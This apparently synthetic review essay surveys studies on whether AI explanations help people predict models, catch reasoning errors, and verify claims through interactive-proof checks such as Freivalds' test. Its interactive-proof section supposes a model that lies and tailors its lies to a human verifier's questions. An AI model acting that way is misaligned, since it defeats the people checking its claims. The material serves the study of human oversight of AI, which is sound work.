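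But knowing that the model will answer "positive" does not tell anyone whether the review is positive. In an AI-advised decision the model's answer is already on the screen, so being able to predict it does not directly help the reader. Anyone can tell that this review is mostly negative by reading it. Once they know that, they can look at the weights to understand why the model went wrong, but knowing the model's fault would not have given them the right answer.

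People can predict a model without being able to catch its errors, and they can catch its errors without being able to predict it. Someone who memorised the weight that the hotel-review classifier gives to every word could predict every label. But if they had no other way to spot a fake review, they would be right on the same 87% of reviews as the classifier and would catch none of its errors. In the maze experiments, workers could not predict which exit the scripted system would suggest, but they could check a suggestion by following the route. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which measures whether a written justification helps a reader judge if an answer is correct and treats predicting the model as a separate question.

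### Predicting a language model

Recent work on simulatability mostly concerns explanations that language models write about their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. A judge saw a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. For example, the changed version of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" asked about a sports car. The judge then predicted the model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it.

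Both people and language models acting as judges predicted better with the explanation. Among the model judges, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. Without the explanation, the weaker judge scored only 41% on one set of questions, worse than a coin toss, probably because it could decline to guess, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often. Hong and Roth told the human participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, so a participant could score perfectly while believing every answer was false.

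Other results differ on how much these explanations help. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that every model they tested wrote explanations that helped other models predict it, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no gain from two models' explanations across five model judges. Training the two models to explain themselves better helped weak judges and misled strong ones, because the trained explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. The kind of question may explain the difference. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues found that explanations help more on skill tasks than on knowledge tasks.

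Another difficulty, noted in the subtitle of that 2026 paper, is that language models used as judges can bypass explanations. A capable judge may answer the question itself and predict that the model will agree. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing right and wrong outputs. Tests that use model judges are also only indirect evidence about human readers.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes the models easier to predict. They added a cue to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. On a set of exam questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time. The training rewarded reasoning that let a second model work out what the first would have answered without the cue. In practice, the reasoning had to mention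 the professor when the remark had changed the answer and leave the professor out when it had not.

The training raised the second model's score on questions with cues by 35 points, on a scale that counts both missed influences and false alarms. It raised accuracy on ordinary altered questions by only 2 points, and it did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer.

Hase and Potts did not try to change what evidence the model relies on, so a trained model may keep deferring to the professor. Its reasoning could then accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer. A reader would learn that the answer rests on the professor's reported opinion, which is a reason for caution, but would still have to find out whether the professor was right.

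### The same meals in two tasks

In experiments, asking people to predict a model's output is a convenient substitute for having them make a real decision, because it directly measures what they have understood. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which came before their work on forcing, tested whether the substitute gives the same results. The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that was right about 75% of them.

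In the prediction task, 183 people learned how much of each meal was fat and predicted whether the AI would judge it to be above a given share. In the decision task, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. Both tasks used two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals for which the AI had the fat content. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and for one meal it listed avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

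People in the prediction task trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. People in the decision task trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks are a poor guide to real decisions, partly because they force people to attend to the explanation, which someone making a real decision can ignore.

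The reversal is good evidence against relying on people's ratings. It is weaker evidence against prediction tasks, since the design people preferred while predicting was the one that later helped people catch errors. With only two designs, that agreement could easily be luck.

### When prediction is the right goal

Simulatability is the right measure for debugging and auditing, where people need to know what a model will do across many cases. An official who wants to know whether a bail model relies on race does not need to know whether any particular defendant will reoffend. The apartment study includes an example of debugging. The researchers could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they constructed apartments on which it would fail. They had time and a reason to look for faults, while the participants' task was to price an apartment.

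An audit requires an explanation that is faithful to the model, unlike a single decision that the reader can check. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when given a misleading explanation as when given one that revealed the bias. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which even data scientists overtrusted and misused interpretability tools.

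Knowing a model's habits can also help with everyday decisions, if there are enough of them. The doctor in the lung-scan example benefited from knowing where the system tended to fail, but someone has to discover such a pattern first. For example, a fraud analyst's model might be right on only 40% of purchases of one unusual kind, which make up a tenth of the total. In 30 purchases, the analyst would see about three of that kind and learn that the model was wrong on about two of them, provided that someone reported the outcomes. Many experiments end after about 30 decisions. Participants in the first apartment experiment had no chance to learn from experience, because none of their ten practice apartments combined one bedroom with several bathrooms.

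An explanation could shorten this learning by showing the analyst why the model fails on those purchases. Testing this would require an AI system whose errors follow a pattern and two groups of people who make many decisions with feedback, one with explanations and one without. The researchers would then remove the explanations and measure how many wrong answers and how many right ones each group rejects on new cases. A third group should read only a sentence describing where the system fails, because if people learn less from the explanations than from that sentence, the explanations are hardly worth showing.

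Existing results cover parts of this design. The red warning in the apartment study helped people correct the model, but it flagged each odd case instead of letting them learn to recognise such cases. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned some of their assistant's weaknesses, but their accuracy improved little. Bansal and colleagues' book-review task combined highlights with feedback, and people did slightly better when the system was wrong. The researchers didn't test people without the highlights afterwards, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from what people had learned about the system or from what the highlights showed them in each review.

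## Written reasoning for problems the reader cannot solve

Someone who asks a language model a single hard question has no chance to learn where the model tends to fail. They usually get written steps with the answer and have to judge the answer from those steps.

Written reasoning can let readers check an answer they could not have found themselves, just as a route drawn through a maze can. If the starting facts are right, each step follows from what came before, and nothing is missing, the conclusion must be right. But checking a step takes some knowledge, and readers without it can judge only whether the text sounds competent.

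### An integral with four options

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and offers four options: $\pi^2/4-2$, $\pi^2/4+2$, $\pi^2-e^{\pi/2}$ and $\pi^2+e^{\pi/2}$. The AI system chose the first, which is right. Its reasoning amounts to three steps:

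1. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ leaves $x^2\cos x$ unchanged and turns $1/(1+e^x)$ into $1/(1+e^{-x})$. These two fractions add up to 1, so the integral equals the integral of $x^2\cos x$ from 0 to $\pi/2$.
2. The slope of $(x^2-2)\sin x + 2x\cos x$ is $x^2\cos x$, so the integral is the change in that function between 0 and $\pi/2$.
3. The function equals $\pi^2/4-2$ at $\pi/2$ and 0 at 0.

Finding the function in the second step takes two rounds of integration by parts, but confirming it takes only one differentiation. A reader who can't differentiate would find the step just as plausible with a sign reversed.

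A different explanation would let more people check this answer. Between the two limits, $x^2\cos x$ never rises above about 0.55, and the denominator is always greater than 1. The curve therefore stays below 0.55 over an interval of length $\pi$, so the area under it is less than 1.8. The other three options, about 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7, are all too large. With a graph of the curve, a reader would need to know only that an integral measures an area. None of the explanations written for this problem used this argument.

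### Four cells and an average

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether written steps let readers check an answer, because a reader who blindly accepts an accurate model's answers also scores well. Zhu and colleagues propose measuring "error verifiability", which is how well a justification lets a rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rater first judges an answer without the justification, and a rater then judges it with the justification. The answer may be right or wrong, and the first judgement may be correct or not, which gives four cells. Within each cell, the researchers take the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The measure is the plain average of the four shares:

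$$v = \tfrac14\left(v_{\text{right, accepted}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}}\right).$$

The second word in each label gives the rater's judgement without the justification.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The table compares two hypothetical justifications, one fluent but hard to check and one that exposes mistakes.

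| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly with the fluent text | Judged correctly with the checkable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted unaided | 80 | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| Right answer, rejected unaided | 10 | 9 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Wrong answer, accepted unaided | 5 | 0 (0%) | 3 (60%) |
| Wrong answer, rejected unaided | 5 | 1 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Error verifiability | | 0.53 | 0.79 |

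Both readers judge 90 answers correctly, but the first catches one error in ten and the second catches eight in ten. The measure reflects that difference because it gives five wrong answers as much weight as 80 right ones. For the same reason, a high score does not mean that the justification would improve decisions in ordinary use, where right answers are far more common than wrong ones.

The score also needs a baseline, because a rater can score well without any help from the justification. A rater who judges each answer afresh and is right 85% of the time in every cell scores 0.85. Ignoring the justification and repeating the first judgement gives a score of exactly 0.5, because that judgement is right in two cells and wrong in the other two.

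Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They drew ten answers from each cell, and language models made the unaided judgements that defined the cells. Each student judged eight answers with the model's reasoning and eight without it, and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each figure comes from roughly 143 judgements, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest gain or a modest loss from seeing the reasoning.

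Judging by their scores without the reasoning, these students could often solve the problems themselves. They also had to pass a test that involved finding errors in worked solutions to enter the study. Written steps would have helped a weaker group more.

The language models that served as raters gained much more from the justification. When they had to reply at once, they judged 55.0% of the same answers correctly without it and 84.8% with it. When they could reason briefly first, they judged 85.0% correctly without it. So the justification seems to have replaced reasoning that the models could have done themselves.

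### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

For their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters. The raters' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this high, though by the usual convention it is moderate.

The researchers followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. Developers train these models first on ordinary text, then on example answers, and finally on pairs of answers with one marked as better, a stage called preference training. Tulu's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 32% to 88% over the whole process. The researchers conclude that the measure hardly changed.

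Their detailed figures are more favourable to training. The measure rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the raw to the released model in all eight combinations of model and question set, and most of the gain came from training on example answers. Preference training alone changed the measure by between −0.03 and +0.05, so the claim that it brings no consistent improvement is better supported.

The one consistent effect of preference training was that, in all eight combinations, raters accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers they had rejected unaided. This is the deference that Fok and Weld describe, here produced by better-written text. On the word problems, raters who read Tulu's original justifications caught 72% of the errors they had missed unaided. With justifications from the preference-trained Tulu, raters caught 60%.

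The comparison of seven finished models supports the same conclusion, with more exceptions than the paper suggests. On the word problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57 on the measure, while Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, was right 78% of the time and scored 0.80. Of the wrong DeepSeek-V3 answers that raters had rejected unaided, they still rejected only 26% after reading its justifications. On the competition problems, however, a strong model, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest score, 0.83.

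A strong model also errs mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to see however the model explains itself. It errs rarely, too. Half of DeepSeek-V3's score depends on the 1.5% of competition answers it got wrong. The raters could reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging one with a justification, which may explain some of the errors they stopped catching. The seven models are also well behind today's strongest.

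### Notes from a second opinion

Zhu and colleagues next rewrote the justifications while keeping the answers the same. Numbered steps, a more formal style and a shorter text all lowered the measure on the grade-school problems for all three models. Making the model sound unsure when its confidence was low usually gained less than 0.02. Doing so for every answer worked about as well, because low confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

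Two methods raised the measure, and both added information missing from the original justification. In the first, a model compares the justification with other answers to the same question and rewrites it to point out where they disagree. This raised the measure by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. In the second, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim in the justification, and a visible note follows any claim it finds false or cannot verify. This raised the measure by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

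The result fits Guo and colleagues' theorem, since a disagreement between answers contains new evidence and a restyled text does not. But no person read the rewritten justifications. The second method also resembles the maze route that turned blue at the wall, because the software must already have identified the wrong claims. A reader who sees a note that marks a claim as false is relying on the second model's judgment, and someone with access to that model could ask it the question directly.

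A less reliable checker can narrow the search for errors, but the reader still has to check each sentence it flags. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks up factual claims on the web and tests inferences with a logic solver. On 13 long reasoning traces, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Sixteen people who tried the program rated it highly for locating errors, but the researchers did not test whether these participants were more accurate than people reading plain text. Another approach, prover–verifier training, trains the model itself to write steps that a weaker model can check.

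### Exam problems with and without the reasoning

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, so they recruited high-school graduates online. They gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly.

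The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, the raw text the model produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments on both sides, all written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Judged correctly |
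|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than chance, so the researchers had mostly found readers who could not check the answer alone.

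Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. The table supports the first claim for one-sided arguments, which had the highest acceptance rate for wrong answers, but not for full traces. People who read full traces accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones. They matched the two-sided group in overall accuracy, and nearly matched it in the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

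The paper also reports that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the answer-only group had the highest share, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the four groups with explanations. The researchers attribute this to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, though that limitation applies equally to the other groups.

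These differences are all small for a study of this size, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. With about 200 judgements per condition, the difference between two overall accuracies has a standard error of about 5 points, so the largest difference, 60.4% against 53.8%, is about 1.3 standard errors. For wrong answers alone, with about 100 judgements per condition, the standard error is about 7 points. The two-sided group's advantage on these is about 1 standard error over the answer-only group and 1.6 over the one-sided group. The clearest effect is that people who read traces accepted right answers more often, by about 2.2 standard errors, but this is the largest of many possible comparisons.

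Even these figures treat all the judgements as independent, although each person made eight and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The study offers some evidence that explanations slightly help readers who can't solve the problems themselves, but not enough to rank the kinds of explanation.

At the rates in the table, people in every condition would have scored higher by accepting every answer than by judging each one if the model had been right more than about 65% of the time.

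### What an argument against the answer adds

Two-sided arguments might still help people who can't solve a problem, and Si and colleagues found a similar advantage on factual claims. For the integral, the case against the answer describes two mistakes a person could make. One is misapplying the symmetry in the first step. The other is getting −1 instead of 1 for a later integral, which would make the answer the second option. There is no claim that the AI system made either mistake, and it had not.

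The two-sided argument may simply make readers more cautious. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, compared with the one-sided argument. Caution alone would lower both rates about equally, and the 5-point difference is too small to rule that out here.

A reader might also learn from the quality of the two cases. If the case against an answer consists of vague possibilities, an attempt to find fault with the answer has failed. If it names a specific step as wrong, the reader can check that step instead of the whole solution. Both signals depend on whether the model that wrote the arguments can recognise the error. That model did not write the answers, so the two-sided group may have benefited from a second opinion, as in the methods that worked for Zhu and colleagues.

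To find out, researchers could count how often the argument against a wrong answer names the actual mistake. If people benefit only when the argument names the mistake, the arguments are helping them verify answers. Another group could read the same general warnings beside every answer, which would measure the effect of caution by itself, much as random shading did for the hotel reviews.

Two-sided arguments do not seem especially helpful to people who cannot solve a problem. When participants said they could not solve one, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, 51.2% with the one-sided argument and 46.7% with the answer alone. Accuracy was highest with two-sided arguments only when participants thought they might solve the problem given more time.

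Full traces may help such readers by showing signs that the model was struggling. People called 44% of the traces unhelpful and accepted only 36% of the answers that came with them. Based on the published rates, about 56% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 45% of the answers whose traces people found helpful. An unhelpful trace would therefore be a weak warning that the answer is unreliable, and like the lung-scan highlights, it would not show the right answer.

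A summary of a model's reasoning could easily leave out signs of uncertainty. A participant in the study by Chen and colleagues examined a trace in which the model first gave a baseball player's statistic as uncertain, then later repeated it as established fact without any new evidence. Someone who read only the later steps would not see that the number had been uncertain.

### Graphs, plans and plain steps

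On easier problems, readers can check every step, but two experiments seem to disagree about which layout makes the faulty one easiest to find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that a graph worked better than plain text. Their 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems, and the researchers had planted an error in nine of the ten. There were nine types of error, including a wrong calculation, a missing step and a mistaken unit.

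One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others saw the same steps in an interactive layout, either as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph with quantities as points and the operations connecting them as lines. The interactive versions also showed a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. People found the faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph, 80.1% with the code, 79.3% with the highlighted text and 66.1% with plain text.

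With about 30 people per layout and nine errors each, a 19-point gap between graph and plain text is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper prints the same test statistic for three different outcomes, so at least two must be wrong, but the separate comparison of graph and plain text is also significant ($p < 0.001$). The experiment can't show whether the graph itself helped or the summary and colours.

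The study also provides little evidence about deciding whether to accept an answer. People judged solutions as right or wrong with 85.6% accuracy using the graph and 73.5% using plain text, but someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Each person saw only one sound solution, so the study can't reliably measure how often the graph made people reject correct reasoning.

In the other experiment, plain steps did best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats for problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The researchers planted one error in some of the texts.

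| Format | Faulty step found | Sound text called faulty | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Problem split into smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answer first, little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

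The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structure that does not help them verify. But another structured format, which splits the problem into smaller questions, did almost as well as plain steps.

These percentages come from small samples. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so there were at most 50 judgements per format, divided between sound and faulty texts. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five people. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is too large to be due to chance alone, but people who had already read a sound version of the problem knew the solution when they read a faulty one.

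The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different layouts, while Lim and colleagues used a separate prompt for each format, so their structured versions contained different text. A plan adds sentences that the reader has to compare with the solution, while a graph shows where each number came from. The errors also differed. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, which people found in plain text almost every time, so a better layout had little room to help.

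### Logic questions with every option explained

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used errors that a model had made on its own. They gave 80 students ten hard LSAT questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The table shows what the 20 students in each group did.

| What people saw | Followed the right answers | Replaced wrong answers with the right one | Overall accuracy |
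|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Unlike most explanations in earlier experiments, the model's explanations raised both rates, and only the group that saw them beat the model's 60% accuracy. Compared with showing the answer alone, explanations improved overall accuracy by about five standard errors. They improved the rate of replacing wrong answers by about 2.7 standard errors, but that result comes from only four questions. The study had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show complementary performance in the full sense.

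Bansal and colleagues had found no such gain on LSAT questions, perhaps because their explanations covered less. Those explanations supported the recommended answer and, in some versions, the system's second choice. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for a sentence or two on every option and how it related to the argument in the question. Students could therefore compare the case for the recommended option with the cases for the others. They could also check each sentence against the options and the argument, which were on the screen. Testing another group that saw only the explanation of the recommended option would show how much the comparison mattered.

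The four experiments on people's use of written reasoning differ in so many ways that their results can't be averaged:

| Study | Task | Errors | People per condition | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Hard exam problems | The model's own | 25 | Judged correctly: 60.4% with two-sided arguments or traces, 53.8% with the answer only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Grade-school arithmetic | Planted | About 30 | Faulty step found: 85.2% with a graph, 66.1% with plain text |
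| Lim and colleagues | Short arithmetic, logic and fact questions | Planted | 50, who all saw every format | Faulty step found: 95.5% with plain steps, 57.1% with a plan first |
| Cohen and colleagues | LSAT questions | The model's own | 20 | Answered correctly: 72.5% with explanations, 48.5% with the answer only |

The effects were generally larger when readers could test more of the reasoning. A student can redo a multiplication or compare a sentence with an argument on the screen, but a high-school graduate can't confirm a step in university-level chemistry. Studies that plant errors probably make written reasoning look more useful than it is, because a single altered step in a sound solution tends to contradict the steps around it. When a model makes its own error, it may misinterpret the problem from the start and reason consistently from there.

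Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on puzzles where people choose the missing picture in a grid of abstract shapes, a task in which the reader can't easily compare the text with the evidence. They gave 100 students ten hard puzzles, again with a model that was right on six. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. People who read written explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They replaced only 16.2% of the model's wrong answers with the right one, the lowest rate of any group with AI help.

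In a smaller experiment with 27 students and the same kind of puzzle, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw a written or heatmap explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A written description of how shapes change across a grid resembles the written route through the maze, since the reader has to translate each phrase back into the picture before checking it. But the models and the quality of their explanations also differed between the puzzles and the logic questions, so the pictures may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

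## Checking a long claim one piece at a time

Few answers can be checked as quickly as a route through a maze. Suppose a language model produces a conference schedule along with the claim that it has no conflicts. One speaker booked into two overlapping sessions would prove the claim false, but to prove it true, the organiser would have to go through every speaker, room and pair of sessions.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that the person ask for small details to check instead of one explanation of the whole claim. They adopt Fok and Weld's criterion of verifiability and borrow the method from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying, and can become justifiably confident in a claim without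 knowing how the prover works.

### Questions, checks and a threshold

The claim stays fixed during the review, and so do the records it refers to. Each round then has four steps:

1. The person asks about one part of the claim.
2. The model supplies the details.
3. The person checks them, and rejects the claim if the check fails.
4. If the check passes, it adds to the evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise asks another question.

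The organiser might ask whether a speaker called Lee can attend both their sessions. If the records put Lee's keynote at 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel at 10:15 to 10:45, the claim fails, regardless of the model's answer. A person who runs out of rounds before reaching the threshold also rejects the claim, so a rejection doesn't always mean the claim is false.

A question provides evidence about a claim only if a false claim would have a known minimum chance of failing the check, however the model answers. A request for clarification doesn't meet this condition. The organiser can guarantee a minimum chance by listing every requirement before the conversation starts and drawing from the list at random. They may also follow up on entries that look suspicious, but the model's answers could steer those questions away from a conflict, so only the share of rounds that the organiser sets aside for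 random draws counts towards the guarantee.

### Two ways to be wrong

Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let $k$ be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. One check then catches a false claim with probability at least $k(1-q)$, so the claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - k(1-q).$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. Someone who will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim sets the threshold at 20.

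The first theorem proves that a false claim has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching this threshold. The evidence starts at 1. When the claim is false, each step multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so its average never rises above 1. If the evidence reached 20 more than one time in 20, the average would be higher than that. The bound holds even if the model lies and adapts its lies to the questions.

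The second theorem concerns true claims, and here the model has to be honest. Let $b$ be the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question well enough for the check to pass. A true claim is sure to survive $n$ checks if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly every time, so the person accepts it with probability at least

$$(bk)^n.$$

This also requires that $n$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and that the person has time for them.

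More checks therefore make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, $q$ is 0.2, the model always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. After two checks, a false claim passes at most 4.5% of the time and a true one at least 96.9% of the time. After 11 checks, a false claim has almost no chance of passing, but a true one is guaranteed to pass only 80% of the time.

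Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and a person who is right 60% of the time alone solves every rejected case without help. If the error rates are at these bounds, the earlier arithmetic on catching errors gives the pair an accuracy of 94.6% with two checks and 88.8% with 11. The second figure is below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer unchecked.

Both theorems take $q$, $k$ and $b$ as given. The structure of the task can determine $q$, as it does when items are drawn at random from a complete list. The person's reliability is harder to establish. $k$ must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model gives accurate details in a confusing form, so an average success rate from a trial would not be enough to establish it.

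### When random checks cost more than a full check

Suppose a schedule breaks one of its $J = 20$ requirements. A random draw misses the broken requirement with probability 19/20, so $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(19/20)^n$, which is 5.1% after 58 draws and 4.8% after 59. The organiser therefore needs 59 random checks to bring the risk down to 5% or less, while checking each requirement once takes 20 and is certain to find the conflict. If the organiser skips requirements already drawn, reaching 5% still takes 19 checks, only one fewer than checking the whole list.

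Human error makes random checks even less attractive. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly. Reaching the threshold takes 332 passed checks in a row, or 1,663 if only one question in five is chosen at random. The guaranteed chance that a sound schedule passes even 332 checks is below one in a quadrillion. They acknowledge that checking all 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule is sound if nobody made mistakes.

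The number of draws needed depends on the share of requirements that a false claim breaks, not on the length of the list. If every faulty schedule broke at least a quarter of its requirements, 11 draws would be enough for a list of 20 or of 20,000. But one double-booked speaker is enough to make the claim false, so the organiser can't assume that a faulty schedule breaks that many. If 59 draws all pass, the organiser has good evidence for a weaker claim, that the schedule breaks fewer than one requirement in 20, whatever the length of the list. To confirm the original claim with little checking, the organiser would need a kind of check that is likely to fail if there is a single error anywhere.

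### Freivalds' test

Such a check exists for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two $d \times d$ matrices $A$ and $B$ takes $d^3$ multiplications. Suppose a model gives a matrix $C$ as the product $AB$. Rusins Freivalds published a test in 1977 that picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones, computes $Bt$, and checks whether $A(Bt)$ equals $Ct$. That takes $3d^2$ multiplications, or 1,200 instead of 8,000 when $d$ is 20.

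Here is a small case in which the last entry of $C$ should be 12:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $t$ is $(1,1)$, then $Bt$ is $(2,4)$ and $A(Bt)$ is $(10,22)$, but $Ct$ is $(10,21)$, so the test catches the error. If $t$ is $(1,0)$, then $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ are both $(4,10)$, and the test misses it. Of the four possible columns, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

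Each test catches a wrong product with probability at least one half. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in some row and some column $k'$. If the other entries of $t$ stay fixed, changing entry $k'$ from 0 to 1 changes the result in that row, so the result can be zero for at most one of the two values. The possible columns $t$ therefore come in pairs, and at least one of each pair exposes the error. Five independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Checking random entries of a 20 × 20 product, with replacement, would take 1,197 draws to find a single wrong entry with 95% probability.

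### Five small tests against one multiplication

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use this test to argue that several small checks can succeed where one complete check falls short. They call a review certified if the bounds guarantee that it meets a target for each kind of error. Here the person may accept a false product at most 5% of the time and must accept a true one at least 90% of the time. Both reviews in the table use the same total effort and the same arithmetic tool.

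| Review of a 20 × 20 product | False product accepted | True product accepted | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% | Yes |

Direct multiplication exposes every error when done correctly, but the paper assumes the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, and a mistake might lead them to accept a false product. Each small test is weaker, but the paper assumes the person gets each one right about 99% of the time, and a false product has to pass all five. The margin is narrow, because with four tests the risk of accepting a false product would be 6.5%, and with six the person would accept true products less than 90% of the time.

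The comparison depends on how much harder one big check is than a small one, and the paper picks those numbers for illustration. It gives direct multiplication a mental load of 0.20 and each test a load of at most 0.014. Halving the load for direct multiplication would certify it too. Direct multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations and one test takes 2,340, about a seventh as many. If load rose in proportion to arithmetic, each test would have a load of 0.03, and the guaranteed chance that a true product passes all five tests would be only 88.7%, below the target.

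Freivalds' test also needs no conversation, since the person can run it on any product they are given. Few everyday claims have a test like it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves guarantees for a wider class of tasks, in which a program does the checking and occasionally asks a person for a judgment. But it treats the person's judgments as correct by definition, so the guarantees don't account for human mistakes.

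### A language model in the person's place

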